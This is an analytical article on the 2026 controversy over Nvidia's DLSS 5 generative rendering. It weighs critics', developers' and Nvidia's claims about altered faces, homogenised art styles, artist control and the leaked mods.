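Digital Foundry had seen the demonstrations in person and was enthusiastic. *I Don't Think I've Seen a Demo Quite as Astonishing* (Palumbo, 2026) collected its strongest remarks. Oliver Mackenzie called what he saw "probably the most impressive, by quite a lot, game demo" of his time at the site, and said that Starfield, which otherwise looked flat, suddenly resembled a path-traced game. Richard Leadbetter, the site's founder, called the choice between the two versions of Requiem "a bit of a no-brainer".

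Others were hostile from the first day. Nelva (2026), in *Nvidia DLSS 5 Makes Characters Look Like AI Slop*, wrote that DLSS 5 made characters who had looked rendered look like AI art. People commonly use "slop" as an insult for AI-generated material they find generic and careless. HotHardware's *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Backlash* (2026) describes a large number of memes.

Digital Foundry soon qualified its praise. In a follow-up video quoted by Kotaku, Leadbetter said, "I don’t think we did a good enough job on the day," and explained that the team had gone straight from the demonstrations to recording. His colleague Alex Battaglia went further, arguing in Notebookcheck's *Digital Foundry's Alex Battaglia calls DLSS 5 out* that DLSS 5 clearly did more than improve the lighting and that Grace looked like a completely different person.

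On 17 March, Paul Alcorn of Tom's Hardware asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about critics' complaint that DLSS 5 made games look worse, look alike, or look the way Nvidia thought they should. "Well, first of all, they're completely wrong," Huang replied (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang says gamers are 'completely wrong' about DLSS 5*, 2026). He said that developers could fine-tune the AI to match their style, and denied that DLSS 5 was post-processing, calling it "generative control at the geometry level".

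That technical claim was wrong, or at best very misleading. Nvidia's own announcement, published the day before, listed a frame's colours and motion vectors as the inputs. HotHardware's *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Uses 2D Data To Boost Image Quality* points out that the claim conflicts with Nvidia's slides and with Jacob Freeman's answers to Daniel Owen.

Huang was more conciliatory in a long interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast soon afterwards. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he said "I don't love AI slop myself" and accepted that AI-generated content increasingly looks similar. But he maintained that DLSS 5 was different because it followed the artist's geometry and textures, so that "it enhances but it doesn't change anything". He presumably meant that it changes nothing important, since any visible enhancement changes something, but the dispute is about which changes are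 important and who decides.

### What developers said

The executives quoted in Nvidia's announcement all praised DLSS 5. Todd Howard of Bethesda wrote that with it "the artistic style and detail shine through". Jun Takeuchi of Capcom called it an important step for visual fidelity. Charlie Guillemot, co-CEO of Vantage Studios, the Ubisoft company responsible for Assassin's Creed, said it was already helping his team build the worlds they had always wanted. Howard's support seems to have been sincere. Wccftech's *Bethesda Says DLSS 5 Demo Is a “Very Early Look”* reports that he told Digital Foundry he had always wanted his games to look like this.

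Some Capcom and Ubisoft employees learned of the DLSS 5 announcement from the internet. "We found out at the same time as the public," a Ubisoft developer told the news site Insider Gaming, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Capcom and Ubisoft developers surprised by DLSS 5 announcement*. *It's Re-Rendering the Game!* (Thomas, 2026) reports that developers at Capcom were especially shocked because the company had opposed the use of AI in earlier Resident Evil projects. PC Gamer cautions that nobody knows who the Ubisoft source is or how widely the company kept the secret. The quotations show that some people on the teams knew nothing, but not that the art directors were among them.

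According to Notebookcheck, Nvidia replied that it had collaborated with the publishers before the demonstration. Both accounts can be true, since a few managers can approve a demonstration without telling the artists.

Requiem's producer, Masato Kumazawa, later gave the clearest public comment from someone who worked on the game. Video Games Chronicle reports that he took the angry response to Grace's makeover as a positive sign that the team had got her original design right. His careful answer defended the team's Grace without attacking DLSS 5, which a Capcom executive had praised. According to TechRadar, he could not discuss Capcom's involvement.

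Bethesda's official account defended the footage as a very early look that its art teams would adjust. It promised that the effect would be "under our artists’ control, and totally optional for players", as Video Games Chronicle's *‘This will all be under our artists’ control’* reports. Many players were not persuaded. One reply collected by Kotaku suggested letting the artists and developers do the job instead of an AI.

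S-Game, a Chinese studio on Nvidia's March list, announced on 10 April that real artists had made everything in Phantom Blade Zero and that it would not use "AI visual tech that could alter our artists’ original creative intent", according to Kotaku. In *Phantom Blade Zero Dev Appears to Pull DLSS 5 Support*, Palumbo reads the statement as a quiet withdrawal. That is the natural reading, but the wording would still allow S-Game to use DLSS 5 if it decided that the technology did not alter its artists' intent.

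Other people in the industry thought the reaction was mostly about the word "AI". *If DLSS 5 Was Shown as a Next-Gen Hardware Reveal* (Palumbo, 2026) quotes the veteran developer JP Kellams, who argued that "you guys would be going nuts" if Nvidia had shown the same pictures as new hardware. He may be right about part of the audience, but a viewer can object that Grace has different lips without knowing how the picture was made.

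### Can a face change if its geometry doesn't?

Nvidia's main reply on identity is that DLSS 5 does not change the geometry. In its September launch article, Nvidia writes that the facial proportions of its ramen chef remain exactly as the artists designed them.

The animator Mike York, who worked on Death Stranding 2, accepted that the geometry stays the same but thought the claim missed the point. While streaming his reaction to Digital Foundry's video, he noticed that Grace's eyes pointed in different directions, her lips had new wrinkles, and her ear had a different shape. "Every single frame is being painted over," he said, so the player no longer sees the real geometry.

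York is right that an unchanged mesh doesn't guarantee an unchanged face. A screen shows only coloured pixels, and the viewer works out the shape of the face from them. For a matte surface lit by one lamp, a simple rule is

brightness = base colour × cos(angle between the surface direction and the lamp)

Suppose a patch of cheek has a base colour of 0.60 and faces 30 degrees away from the lamp, which gives it a brightness of 0.52. If the model darkens it to 0.42, the patch looks like one that faces 45 degrees away. Darkening the side of a face this way makes the cheek look hollower and the cheekbone higher, although the geometry is unchanged. Make-up artists create the same effect by putting dark powder under a cheekbone.

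Some features depend even less on the mesh, and hair colour doesn't depend on it at all. The edge of a lip is largely a change of colour on continuous skin, so a model can make the lips fuller by shifting that edge a few pixels. Gaze direction depends on where the dark part of the eye meets the white.

Nvidia could fairly answer that lighting always changes how people look. An actor seems older under a bare bulb than by a window, but audiences still recognise the actor. Some of the difference in Grace may be harmless in the same way. Based on the videos, Tom's Guide's *I pixel-peeped DLSS 5* (2026) attributed about 60% of the difference to lighting and material depth and the other 40% to new features such as fuller lips and a sharper jaw. Those percentages are one person's impression, but it is useful to separate the two kinds of change.

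A studio can check whether DLSS 5 has changed a character's face or only its lighting. It can render the same mesh and skin offline, with many light paths per pixel, under several plausible lighting setups. If one of these renders resembles the DLSS 5 version, lighting can account for the change. If the lips are fuller in the DLSS 5 version than in any of the renders, the model has redrawn them. The renders can't serve as an exact target, because the studio's skin material is simplified, but they can catch this kind of error.

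Leadbetter pointed out that only one shot of Grace differed greatly from the original, and Palumbo found her largely unchanged in another. That weakens the charge that DLSS 5 replaces every face it processes. But a character whose face changes between shots can look like two people, and viewers notice this more easily than a small, consistent change.

The March pictures are poor evidence of how DLSS 5 renders faces today, but they disprove the argument that a face keeps its intended look as long as its geometry is unchanged.

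### Does it make games look alike?

On the day of the announcement, Brecher argued in *Nvidia DLSS 5 turns every game into AI slop* that DLSS 5 gave different games the same increasingly common AI style. He acknowledged that Oblivion Remastered looked more detailed and realistic, but said it was also much brighter, had cooler colours and no longer looked like Oblivion to him. Tom's Guide, which was far more favourable overall, noticed something similar in Nvidia's own Zorah scene, where more cinematic light replaced a warm hue and deliberate shadows.

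There is a plausible mechanism. When a frame leaves something open, a trained model fills it in with what was typical of its training pictures. As a rough approximation,

result = (1 − pull) × original + pull × typical

If the model pulled each scene's average brightness halfway toward its typical value of 0.50, a gloomy dungeon at 0.20 would rise to 0.35 and a sunny street at 0.60 would fall to 0.55. Each picture might look fine by itself, but the difference between them would shrink from 0.40 to 0.20. Differences in skin, hair or facial contrast could shrink in the same way. These numbers are invented, and the real pull could be much weaker, because a good model would respond to the dungeon's darkness instead of ignoring it.

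Ray tracing starts from the lights and materials the artists chose, so an unusual material gives an unusual result. DLSS 5 has to infer the material from the picture, and is most likely to get it wrong when the material is unusual. Defenders can point out that ray tracing also applies the same laws of optics to every game, and nobody says it makes them all look alike, but this difference limits the comparison.

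Huang replied that studios can steer the style. He told Fridman that they could train their own models and might in future prompt DLSS 5, for example to produce a cartoon look. The release version instead offers three models that Nvidia trained, with settings for strength. Lowering the strength reduces the pull but doesn't change what the model learned as typical. In the example, halving the pull would leave the dungeon at about 0.28, still brighter than the artists made it.

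Ryan Shrout, an analyst who tried the March demonstrations, rejected the comparison with an Instagram beauty filter. He argued that faces drew so much attention because they had lagged behind game environments, which have been photorealistic for some time. That would explain why faces change more than walls, but not why a particular face would get fuller lips.

The worry that DLSS 5 makes games look alike is reasonable, but there is still little evidence for it. Brecher and others compared a handful of scenes from an early version. A proper test would measure whether faces and colours across many games are more similar with DLSS 5 on than off, and the four games that officially support it are too few for such a test.

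### Who in a studio decides?

In response to the charge that DLSS 5 overrides artists, Nvidia says studios choose to adopt it and control the result. It told Thomas that DLSS 5 "honors the artistic intent" and that artists can adjust the effect or exclude specific objects. Huang said artists could decide not to use it.

Companies do have a choice about opting in. Nvidia can't add official support to a game without its developer, and S-Game faced no visible penalty for its statement. But "the artist" in Huang's answer covers many people with different powers. A character artist shapes Grace's face, a lighting artist places the lamps, an art director approves the scene, and an executive signs the agreement with Nvidia. Techdirt's *Deep Breath* (2026) accepts that a developer who adopts and customises DLSS 5 has consented to it, but distinguishes that consent from the position of the individual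 artist, who usually doesn't own the art.

Individual artists have never had the final say in a large production. Art directors darken scenes, recolour costumes and reject finished faces. If an art director tunes DLSS 5 scene by scene, a character artist may dislike the result, but this kind of decision is familiar. DLSS 5 is new in that nobody in the studio chooses each change. The director approves or restrains detail that a model generates, and may not see how it looks in every frame of a long game.

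The objection is much stronger when the publisher makes the decision without the art team. The reports from Capcom and Ubisoft suggest that something like this happened with the March demonstration, though that was not a release. Players can't tell from the menu who tuned the effect. It is a good sign if a studio explains which of its artists tuned it, as Everstone has to some extent, and a bad sign if only executives speak about it.

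Huang thought critics had the wrong impression that studios would ship their games as usual and Nvidia would then "post-process" them. He said DLSS was not intended for that. But the impression was understandable, because Nvidia had introduced DLSS 5 with games that were already on sale. Hogwarts Legacy then received it more than three and a half years after its release.

Adding DLSS 5 late can still respect the work if the original art director is available or the studio has kept the concept art and lighting notes. Otherwise, the people who set the masks must guess what the original artists wanted. Players can turn DLSS 5 off and see the original version, but that gives those artists no say in the new one.

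### What "filter" would have to mean

Many critics dismissed DLSS 5 as "just an AI filter". PCGamesN made the same criticism in its headline and argued that access to deeper game data would have made DLSS 5 more artistically grounded. The word "filter" has several meanings, and whether the criticism is true depends on which one is meant.

| Meaning of "filter" | Is it true of DLSS 5? |
|---|---|
| A process that takes a drawn frame and returns an altered one | Yes. It also uses motion vectors and information from earlier frames, but it changes only pixels. |
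| A fixed formula that treats every picture the same way, like a sepia effect | No. The model responds to the materials, objects and light it recognises. |
| A beauty filter that moves faces towards one ideal | Not as Nvidia describes its purpose, but the March picture of Grace looked like the work of one. |
| An effect that someone adds without the studio's involvement | Not in officially supported games, but yes in mods. |

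Huang denies that DLSS 5 works on the frame, but in the first sense it does, because it takes in colours and motion vectors and returns altered pixels. Super Resolution does the same, and few people call that an attack on artists. Unlike DLSS 5, though, it has a correct result to aim for. Film colourists also alter finished pictures all the time, and directors regard this as part of their art.

The word is therefore not enough to determine whether DLSS 5 respects a game's artists. PC Gamer came closer to the difficulty when it described a disconnect between the ground truth of a game and the DLSS 5 layer. Even full access to the engine would only partly solve this, because the engine could supply Grace's true hair colour but not Capcom's reasons for wanting her to look tired or afraid.

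### How the mods and NBA 2K27 moved opinion

Nvidia said little about the criticism for months, according to *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Hands Over Full Control To Artists* (Mujtaba, 2026). At SIGGRAPH in July, the company presented DLSS 5 as "AI expanding graphics" rather than replacing them, and stressed the artists' controls.

Studios lost those controls when DLSS 5 leaked in late August. Hobbyists put it into games whose developers had never agreed to it, "often with hilarious results", according to TechSpot's *Nvidia DLSS 5 is getting modded into just about every game* (2026). In GamesRadar+'s *I yassified Michael*, whose headline refers to a main character of Grand Theft Auto V, the writer wanted the trend to stop. Greenbaum (2026), in *Nvidia DLSS 5 Has Leaked, And It's Even Worse Than You Think*, reported that people who tried the leaked version found the picture markedly worse.

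These mods are a poor guide to an official version, but they support the critics on one point, since they show what the model does when no artist restrains it. They also weaken Huang's assurance about finished games, because a company that welcomes modding can't promise that only a game's own artists will decide how the game looks. Nvidia didn't release the file for this use, but Huang endorsed modding in general in the same interview in which he rejected the idea of post-processing shipped games. He told Fridman "We love mods" and praised a tool for bringing new technology to old games.

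On 31 August, Creative Bloq's *The Nvidia DLSS 5 controversy continues* suggested that gamers might have judged DLSS 5 too quickly. But a day later, Hardawar (2026), in *NVIDIA's DLSS 5 Launches With NBA 2K27 On September 3*, still saw little reason to celebrate.

After the official version came out in NBA 2K27, reviewers found the effect restrained, and their main complaint became the loss of speed for a modest gain. The calmer version of Hogwarts Legacy drew jokes that nothing had changed, almost the reverse of the jokes about Grace. This shift is in what journalists and vocal players wrote, and without a survey it is hard to know how far it extends to players in general. It also doesn't show that the critics were wrong in March, because they were looking at a different model with much stronger settings. Their objections may even have encouraged Nvidia and the studios to weaken the effect.

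NBA 2K27 was also an easy case. The game imitates television, and the model was trained on real-world pictures, so it was trained to produce nearly the look the studio wants. If DLSS 5 makes a player's skin look more like skin on television, it serves the artists' intent almost by definition. The remaining risk is that individual players will look less like themselves, which people can check against photographs.

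Requiem is harder, even though it also looks realistic, because Grace is invented and her exact face exists only in Capcom's work. A cartoon-like game would be harder still. Its artists may shade a cheek with two flat tones and a hard edge between them, and draw a black line around the jaw. A model that has learned how real light behaves can mistake the flat tones for missing shading and the line for a shadow. Tom's Guide asked in March what controls Nvidia would offer for such games. Huang told Fridman that DLSS 5 could also produce "the opposite of photo real", but none of the four games with official support by early December has a cartoon style that would let players check his claim.
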